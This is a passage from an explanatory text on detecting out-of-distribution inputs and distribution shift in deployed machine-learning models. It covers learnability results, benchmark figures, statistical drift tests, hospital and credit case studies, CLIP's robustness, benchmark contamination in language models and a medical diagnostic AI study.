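In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data alone. They use the standard theory of learnability, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will come close to the best available rule under any of the permitted distributions.

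Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are OOD. If the OOD inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, an input in that range is ten times as likely to be OOD as familiar, so the best rule rejects it. If they lie between 2 and 3 instead, the best rule accepts everything up to 1. The training data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm given only this data must produce the same rule for both, and that rule will be far from the best in at least one.

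Fang and colleagues note, however, that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they also give theoretical support for some existing methods. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution instead of requiring one amount that suffices for all. The weaker definition does not help in the example above, where no amount of training data can distinguish the two worlds, so a developer has to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

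### How well the best detectors do now

The benchmark figures have improved a good deal since the older networks in Li and colleagues' average. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on a strong image classifier, EVA02-L, with ImageNet as the familiar data. The lowest FPR95 on each of four OOD collections was:

| OOD images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
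| NINCO, with each image checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers picked the best of the 21 separately for each collection, after seeing the results. EVA02-L's training data also included a larger version of ImageNet, the source of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, so those classes were not entirely new to the model.

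The last row is the researchers' own benchmark. They started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any class, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One example is a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. People had already mistaken each object for a known class, so these images are harder than random unfamiliar pictures. They are also realistic, because they entered the dataset through its ordinary collection process.

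The same study shows how much depends on knowing what to expect. Some models place images and words in a shared space, and can compare an image with the names of both known and unknown things. The detector's score is the share of the image's total similarity that falls on the known names. Averaged over eight such models, the FPR95 on the new benchmark was:

- 77.8% with the best score that used only the known names
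- 74.6% after adding unrelated words from a dictionary
- 58.6% after adding close relatives of each known class, which a language model had suggested
- 13.8% after adding the correct names of the unfamiliar objects

The last figure can't be achieved in practice because it requires knowing the answers. But it shows that these models' features usually contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the harder part is guessing which unfamiliar inputs will appear. This fits Li and colleagues' finding about useful directions.

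On other benchmarks too, out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the known classes. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ImageNet results in which one strong method had an AUROC of 0.94 on OOD images that differed greatly from the known classes, but 0.80 on similar ones.

No score works best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best when the OOD images were similar to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best when the images were more different. On vision transformers, a newer type of network, other scores did best. They also cite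 two medical imaging benchmarks with conflicting results. In one, no score beat the softmax score across all sources of failure, while in the other, feature-based scores did best.

One study used measurements of a new network's features to shortlist detectors likely to work well on it, without any out-of-distribution data. Between two related types of convolutional network, the shortlists cut the loss from choosing a poor detector by 55–80%, compared with always using the best single detector. On ImageNet models and vision transformers, they did about as well as random shortlists of the same size.

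### Detectors for known hazards

Developers often know roughly what could go wrong, such as a camera fogging up or an aircraft approaching a runway at the wrong angle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes inputs outside the conditions a system was designed for from inputs within those conditions that the model learned badly. Engineers can often use simple rules to check directly whether the design conditions hold.

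*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against the intended approach. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail fall within the range of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal features are unlike those behind its correct detections.

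The network made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors rejected 48% of these errors, but they also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31% of the whole test set. In total they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only somewhat better than random rejection. The monitor inside the network was more selective on its own, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors, almost twice the overall rate.

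The simple image checks worked best on damaged images. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the checks rejected all of them. They also rejected the 18% that the network got right, which most pilots would accept. With medium frosted-glass blur, however, the checks caught only about 16% of the errors. Checks like these suit hazards that change an image property they were designed to measure.

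### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain thousands of OOD images, but a deployed system may encounter few. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% misses 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and catches 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 normal inputs, or 495. Only 40 of its 535 alarms are correct, about 7%.

As with the medical test for a disease that became rarer, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on the rate:

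| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row, so neither metric reveals the problem. A rate around 1% is plausible, since the 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set, which was supposed to contain no such images.

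Even if a better score let the detector catch all 100 OOD inputs, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because the threshold would still flag 495 normal inputs. The developer could choose a threshold that accepts 99% of normal inputs, which would cut the false alarms to 99. But if the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, the original detector would then catch only 17 or 18 OOD inputs instead of 40. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a miss does and who has to deal with the alarms.

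### Looking for errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, and it is ambiguous. When they moderately brightened test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. It is unclear whether the brightened images count as out-of-distribution (OOD), but if they do, a perfect OOD detector would reject four correct answers for every wrong one. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, also focuses on detecting errors for this reason.

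Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence-based scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different dataset, no better than chance. But that dataset, built from image captions, uses the same three labels, so accepting those pairs is the right decision if the model judges them correctly.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 datasets with two networks each. Even when the OOD images came from new classes, so the networks misclassified all of them, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It missed more errors under covariate shift. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on detecting OOD images or network errors, and the best monitor was not always the same for both.

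The 7% depends on how many OOD images the test includes. If 1% of inputs were OOD and the classifier were 94% accurate on familiar ones, 10,000 inputs would produce 100 errors on OOD inputs and 594 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would miss 86% of the errors.

Trying to detect errors instead of novelty also partly answers Li and colleagues. Uncertainty about which label to choose is a poor sign of novelty but a sensible sign of error. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison, simple softmax-based scores did best at finding misclassified familiar images. Label uncertainty doesn't help when the model confidently mislabels an unfamiliar object, which is an error by either definition.

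Concept shift can't be detected from a single input with either target. In the earlier marker example, every combination of sign and marker at the new hospital also occurred in the training data, so it was impossible to tell from any one patient's data whether the model's answer was wrong.

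## Can a fall in accuracy be noticed before outcomes are known?

In the marker example, the hospital could have detected the problem only by looking at many patients together. A few hundred would have been enough, because the sign and the marker disagreed for 23% of patients in training and for 50% at the new hospital. Monitoring a population doesn't replace scoring single inputs, though, because one bizarre scan among 10,000 barely changes an average.

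The most direct check is to compare predictions with outcomes, but this is subject to label delay, the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and wants to predict which borrowers will default within two years. If its model starts to fail in January, the lender won't have complete results for that month's loans until two years later, after it has used the model for another 24,000 loans. Early defaults give some warning, but unresolved loans can distort the default rate, as they did in the LendingClub data.

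Some monitoring schemes don't account for the delay before outcomes are known. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to test a rule based on both the size of a shift and the model's measured performance. Their simulation uses each year's outcomes to adjust the model for the next year, but a lender whose loans run for three years would not have most of those outcomes yet.

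### Comparing old data with new

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases that fall into a set of bins, such as ranges of credit score. If q is a bin's share in the old data and p its share in the new data, then:

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q), summed over the bins

Take four bins that each held a quarter of the old cases:

| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution |
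|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 4 (highest scores) | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | | | 0.228 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. The example's PSI, about 0.23, is just below the upper threshold. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis, who did not derive them from any particular size of shift or sample. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that analysts use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed shifts.

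The PSI depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI of n new cases in B bins averages roughly (B − 1)/n. With 50 borrowers and ten bins, that is 0.18, which is high enough to call for an investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the PSI of such a sample exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time when there was no shift. With 500 borrowers and a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1, it almost never exceeded 0.25. They count this as a failure too, but it is one only if a shift of that size matters. In their alternative, the bank decides how far any bin's share may move, such as 5 percentage points, and then tests whether the change exceeds that limit.

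The PSI also ignores the order of the bins. If the new shares had been 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would still be 0.23, although the applicants would have become riskier instead of safer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the formula gives infinity if a bin is empty in one of the two populations.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes the order of values into account and needs no bins. It compares the shares of old and new cases at or below each value, and its result is the largest gap between them. In the example, the cumulative shares at the first three boundaries are 25%, 50% and 75% for the old cases and 10%, 30% and 60% for the new ones. The largest gap at these boundaries is therefore 20 points. Credit analysts also use "KS" for a measure of how well a model separates good loans from bad ones, which requires known outcomes.

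The KS test checks one feature at a time. With 100 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% but makes real shifts harder to detect.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones:

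MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If both batches come from the same distribution, the terms cancel, apart from chance differences. In the earlier example, the measurements used to follow a bell curve centred on zero and are now all almost exactly zero. The average hasn't changed, so comparing averages would not reveal the shift. But if the old standard deviation was 1 and two values a distance d apart have a similarity of exp(−d²/2), then MMD² is 0.58 + 1 − 2 × 0.71, or about 0.16. To check whether chance could produce such a value, an analyst shuffles the old and new cases together many times and recalculates MMD² each time.

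Analysts can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases left out of its training. If both batches come from the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance. With equal numbers of old and new test cases, beating chance at the 5% level takes 59 correct answers out of 100, but only about 5,083 out of 10,000, so large samples can reveal much subtler differences.

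### Which tests catch which shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They added noise, rotated or shifted images, and removed images of one class, then recorded how often each test noticed at a 5% significance level:

| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
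|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output probabilities (KS) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels (KS) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by an untrained network (MMD) | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old and new images, using a trained classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method that performed best overall runs a KS test on each of the class probabilities that the deployed model already produces. It was also among the methods that used the least computation, because it needs only ten tests, one per class, instead of one for each of hundreds or thousands of pixels.

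The type of shift mattered more than the choice of test. The test of output probabilities detected heavy noise 63% of the time with 100 images and every time with 10,000. It detected slight noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. Removing images from one class, a form of label shift, was detected 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were harder to detect than ones that affected half or all of them. These figures come from artificial changes to simple images, so they are a better guide to which shifts are harder to detect than to how many images a hospital would need.

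### Estimating accuracy from inputs alone

Detecting a shift doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost, but the old labelled data can help estimate the loss if the type of shift is known.

Under covariate shift, an analyst can estimate a model's current accuracy by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a model is 95% accurate for younger patients and 70% for older ones. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, its overall accuracy should fall from 90% to 80%. This estimate assumes that the model remains as accurate as before within each age group.

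Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed a method for label shift. One of their examples is a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true rate may be neither 0.1% nor 5%, because the model misses some cases and raises some false alarms. But under label shift the rates of these errors stay the same, so the new prevalence follows from the share of patients flagged:

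prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The 90% test from the earlier example flags 180 of 1,000 people when 10% of them are sick. If it now flags 108, the formula estimates that (0.108 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1% are sick, which is correct for that example. Lipton and colleagues extend this to many classes, replacing the two rates with a table of how often the model confuses each class with each other one. The method works only if the training data include every class that occurs in use and the model responds differently to different classes. Even then, with 1,000 people, chance variation in the number flagged makes the 1% estimate uncertain by about 2.4 percentage points either way.

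A bigger danger is using the formula for the wrong kind of shift. When the Scottish mammography machines got new software, Mia's recall rate rose from around 10% to 24% or more. Anyone who applied the formula to that rise would have wrongly concluded that breast cancer had become much more common.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a way to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabeled cases without naming the type of shift. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-out cases. The analyst finds the confidence level that the same share of held-out cases fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of new cases fall below 0.7, the method estimates an error rate of 25%.

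This average thresholded confidence (ATC) method worked well on many benchmarks. On naturally different versions of ImageNet, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. It did worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. On four such benchmarks, it was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points.

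Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC gives the right answer in a simplified setting where a shortcut becomes less reliable, but there the model also uses a true feature that is always right. In the marker example, the true sign is right only 80% of the time, and ATC fails badly. The training error is 5%, so the threshold must put 5% of training cases below it. These are about 22% of the cases where the features disagree, which make up 23% of all training cases. At the new hospital the features disagree in half of all cases, so ATC estimates the error as 0.5 × 22%, or 11%, when it is actually 50%.

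Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a shift amplifies a model's biases, which makes its own outputs less reliable for estimating its accuracy. They combine its predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measure how well the original model agrees with the combination. This helps if the foundation model makes different mistakes, but it still doesn't check predictions against actual outcomes.

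### Why no method works without assumptions

Unlabelled data can't reveal a model's error without assumptions, as the discussion of error bounds showed. The simplest case is a change in p(y|x) alone. If applicants with a certain record default twice as often as last year but their applications look the same, every statistic calculated from those applications stays the same.

Even when the inputs do change, the same change can be compatible with different levels of accuracy. Return to the 90% test, which used to flag 180 of every 1,000 people and now flags 108. The disease may have become rarer, which is label shift. Or the mix of test results may have changed while each result still implies the same risk, which is covariate shift:

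| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people among 108 positives | 9 | 54 |
| Sick people among 892 negatives | 1 | 11 |
| Accuracy of the test | 90% | 93.5% |

A doctor who sees only the test results can't tell which column is true. More generally, Garg and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the model, nobody can determine its accuracy on new data unless the old data, the new inputs and the assumed type of shift together determine p(y|x). *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) contains a similar proof for models that output a set of possible labels, and confirms that guarantees remain possible under assumptions such as pure label shift. Most methods for estimating performance assume that p(y|x) is unchanged, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Concept shift,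 the most common kind of shift in the studies of tabular data, breaks this assumption.

A few true outcomes can help more than any amount of unlabelled data. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions to fill in missing labels, then corrects the result with a small labelled sample. In the marker example, the model's average confidence of 90.7% implies an error rate of 9.3%. If staff checked 200 random patients and found 100 errors, the correction would raise the estimate to about 50%, give or take about 7 points. The sample has to be random because the first outcomes to arrive may be unusual.

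### Four hospital systems after deployment

Little published evidence shows which warning signs appear before a deployed model's performance declines. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems that one large healthcare organization used in routine care. System A predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B predicted sepsis, System C supported diagnosis in specialist clinics, and System D used scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. The study followed each system for 18 to 24 months and covered about 1.8 million predictions in all. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds in that time.

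All four systems had passed validation, but their performance then declined. The table shows their results at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that:

| System | Usual label delay | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 days | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B | 3–14 days | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| C | 2–8 weeks | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
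| D | 7–30 days | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

In Systems A and B, the AUROC hardly changed in the first six months, although the calibration slope had already fallen clearly below 1. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The LendingClub models also kept their ranking ability while their probabilities became wrong. In System D, by contrast, the AUROC fell early and calibration held up comparatively well.

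System A's calibration intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If this intercept and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% in the later period had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 41%. Errors of this size can change which patients cross an alert threshold.

Kopanitsa then compared the monthly decline in calibration with several possible warning signs. In System A, the standardized association was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late ones, but only −0.05 for changes in patient demographics, which is compatible with no association. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished documentation. Changes in the outcome's frequency had a modest association in Systems A and B (−0.18 and −0.16). In System D, changes in which features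 were available had the strongest association (−0.37).

A hospital can count missing and late inputs when a model makes a prediction, so these signs could give a warning before outcomes are known. Kopanitsa reports that they appeared before or alongside the decline. They are less useful if they appeared alongside it, especially for System A, whose outcomes were available within three days. An early warning would be most useful for System C, which had the longest label delay, but late inputs there had no clear association with calibration.

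The study has one author and covers one organization. Its systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how typical they are. It shows associations but doesn't establish causes. Each system has at most two years of monthly figures, which makes it hard to separate signs that rose together. For instance, a busier hospital might both record data later and treat patients differently.

The predictions may also have affected the outcomes. If System A warned of a deterioration and the staff prevented it, the warning would count as a false alarm, and the model would appear to overestimate risk. Some of the apparent decline in calibration could therefore reflect successful treatment. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it.

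### Harmless shifts and choosing what to watch

A statistical test can correctly detect a shift that doesn't matter for accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The statistical tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer.

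Large samples make this problem worse. With 1,000 cases in each batch, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm at a gap of about 6 percentage points, but with a million in each, it raises one at 0.2 points. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A team that tests 50 features every week at the 5% level should expect about 130 a year even if nothing changes.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, a monitor designed to flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. It had a low false alarm rate in tests and comes with mathematical guarantees. But like any monitor that works without labels, it misses a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

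Teams can reduce false alarms by monitoring the features a model relies on most and the quantities that affect decisions. The share of cases a model flags is often a good choice, since it determines the staff's workload. In Scotland, a monthly chart of Mia's recall rate would have shown the jump at each software upgrade without any data on cancer diagnoses. Counts of missing and late inputs are also easy to collect, and they reveal problems staff can fix.

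When an alarm signals a shift, labeling a small number of cases can show whether the shift matters. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the classifier that separates old from new cases to pick the ones that look newest, then having an expert label them. If the model is wrong about many of these, the shift is probably harmful. This is a useful test of the worst-affected cases, but it overstates the overall error rate.

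Once outcomes arrive, a team can check the possible explanations for a fall in performance in order. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes four steps for credit models. The bank first checks whether chance could explain the fall, then reweights its old loans to match the current mix of products, and then to match the current applicants. Only a decline that remains after these steps suggests that the model itself is outdated. So far, the evidence for the framework comes from simulations.

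A monitoring system also needs testing, because a lack of alerts may only mean that it isn't sensitive enough. Shoeibi and colleagues changed some of the default labels in their loan data to test their checks. The checks detected only the larger changes, so the researchers could not rule out a subtler shift in the real data.

Some changes show up only in how people produce the data. For example, an analyst who saw interest rates become more closely tied to credit scores could have suspected, without waiting for defaults, that subprime lenders had stopped using soft information.

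## Do larger, more broadly trained models escape the problem?

Most of the failures described so far involved models with narrow training data, such as two hospitals' X-rays or one lender's loans. Many developers now start from models trained on images and text from across the internet. Fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to such a model, and it might also handle unfamiliar inputs better. Researchers have had trouble telling these two benefits apart.

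### The ImageNet retest

Before these models arrived, image classifiers lost accuracy even on new test data collected to match the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels. Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

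Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The newest models lost less accuracy on the new pictures than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This suggests that the main cause was not the adaptivity gap, which is the harm done by ten years of tuning models on the same test pictures. If it had been, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Sampling error was only about 1 point with 10,000 pictures. That left the distribution gap, so the researchers concluded that the new pictures must be slightly harder.

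Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why the new test set had harder pictures. ImageNet's creators had kept only pictures whose labels most annotators accepted, so Recht and colleagues chose new pictures with matching acceptance rates, each estimated from about ten people. Suppose 90% of people accept the label of a clear picture, 60% accept the label of a confusing one, and eight out of ten people accept the label of a particular picture. If 90% of the pictures in its collection are clear, there is a 94% chance that this one is clear. If only half the collection is clear, as might be true of unfiltered photographs, the chance is 62%. A new picture was therefore less likely to be clear than an ImageNet picture with the same votes, so the new test set ended up with more confusing pictures.

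When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each picture, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference explained all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy. Most of this well-known failure to generalize happened because the new pictures were harder, for people as well as for models.

### Larger losses at new hospitals and cameras

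Models lose more accuracy under shifts in real applications. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, includes a task called Camelyon17, in which a model decides whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains a tumour. The patches come from five hospitals, which stain and photograph their slides differently. Half of the patches contain tumours, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A standard network was right about 93% of the time on patches from the hospitals it had trained on and 70% of the time on those from a new one.

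In another task, iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from motion-activated cameras. Its score, macro F1, combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of the animals it finds, and gives rare and common species equal weight. The score fell from 47 to 31 out of 100 on cameras that were not in the training data, even though that data came from more than 200 cameras.

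### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues noticed a regularity in their ImageNet results. A straight line predicted each model's new accuracy from its old one:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 75% accuracy on the old pictures would get about 63% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get about 69%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy on a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%. For models trained on ImageNet and tested on the new pictures, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.996). For models that classify land use in satellite images and were tested on images from later years, it explained 98.4%.

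Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training longer, changing the model's size or adding data from the same source moved a model along its line but not off it. For shifts like these, a developer can use an ordinary test to pick the better model, but the test score will overstate how well that model does on the shifted data.

The medical task was an exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on Camelyon17's training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relation between the two accuracies. The linear relation was also weak or absent for some artificial changes, notably a kind of random noise. The 50 copies of one network that D'Amour and colleagues trained also diverged in accuracy on pixelated pictures.

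Researchers only partly understand why some shifts produce a line and others don't. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model in which whether a line appears depends on how the shift changes the correlations among the inputs.

### What CLIP changed

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds the accuracy predicted from its performance before the shift. Few models had much of it until OpenAI released CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

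CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for a caption. In each batch of training pairs, the loss rewards the networks for matching every picture to its own caption:

loss for picture i = −ln [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)], summed over all captions j in the batch

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. A symmetric term matches each caption to its picture. CLIP needs no labelled ImageNet pictures to classify a photograph, because the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the photograph.

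Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of equal accuracy, ResNet-101:

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| The 2019 retest | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Household objects at odd angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 2.7% | 77.1% |

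On the retest, the line predicts 64.4% for both models, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.7 points. The bottom row exaggerates the difference because that collection's creators kept only photographs that a model closely related to ResNet-101 had misclassified.

CLIP's advantage also shrank when it was adapted to a specific dataset. When Radford and colleagues fit a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted collections fell slightly. A hospital that adapts a general model to its own scans could similarly lose accuracy on unfamiliar scans without noticing, since its own test data would show only the improvement.

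### Broader data or a better method?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the amount and variety of its data, in learning from captions, and in its loss function. Any of these might have made it robust.

Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022). They recovered the original captions of more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on the photographs and captions. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs. The captions and the loss function were therefore not enough to explain CLIP's robustness, and the researchers concluded that the main cause was the variety of its training pictures.

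CLIP may not be especially good with unfamiliar pictures. Its web-sized training set contains many sketches and cartoons, so these are a shift for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. To test this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) trained CLIP models on web pictures filtered to contain only natural photographs. They found that a significant part of CLIP's success on other styles had come from training on those styles, and they argue that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalizing.

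"Illusion" is too harsh from a user's point of view, because a model that recognizes sketches is useful however it learned to do so. But the finding gives us less reason to expect the model to handle the next shift, since broad web data covers sketches well but may contain nothing from a mammography machine whose software came out last month.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Outsiders usually can't check what a language model's training data covered, because the leading companies don't publish it. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on how closely it must match a training text. Requiring an exact copy would make almost any long prompt unfamiliar, while accepting any text on the same subject would leave almost none. Sorting road hazards into types raised the same difficulty.

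People post exam questions and benchmark answers online, and web crawlers collect them for training data. A model may then recall an answer it appears to have worked out. This problem, called contamination, makes correct answers to familiar questions look like evidence of skill on unfamiliar ones.

Researchers can check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions by writing new ones of the same kind, as the ImageNet retest did with images. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce the old ones tended to have larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed little sign of the problem. Researchers can also test a model on questions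 published after its training data ends, or on records that were never public.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The strongest recent evidence in favour of large models comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system asks about the patient's history, chooses which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the work.

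Microsoft's AI diagnostic system named the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than from the panel, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases* (2026).

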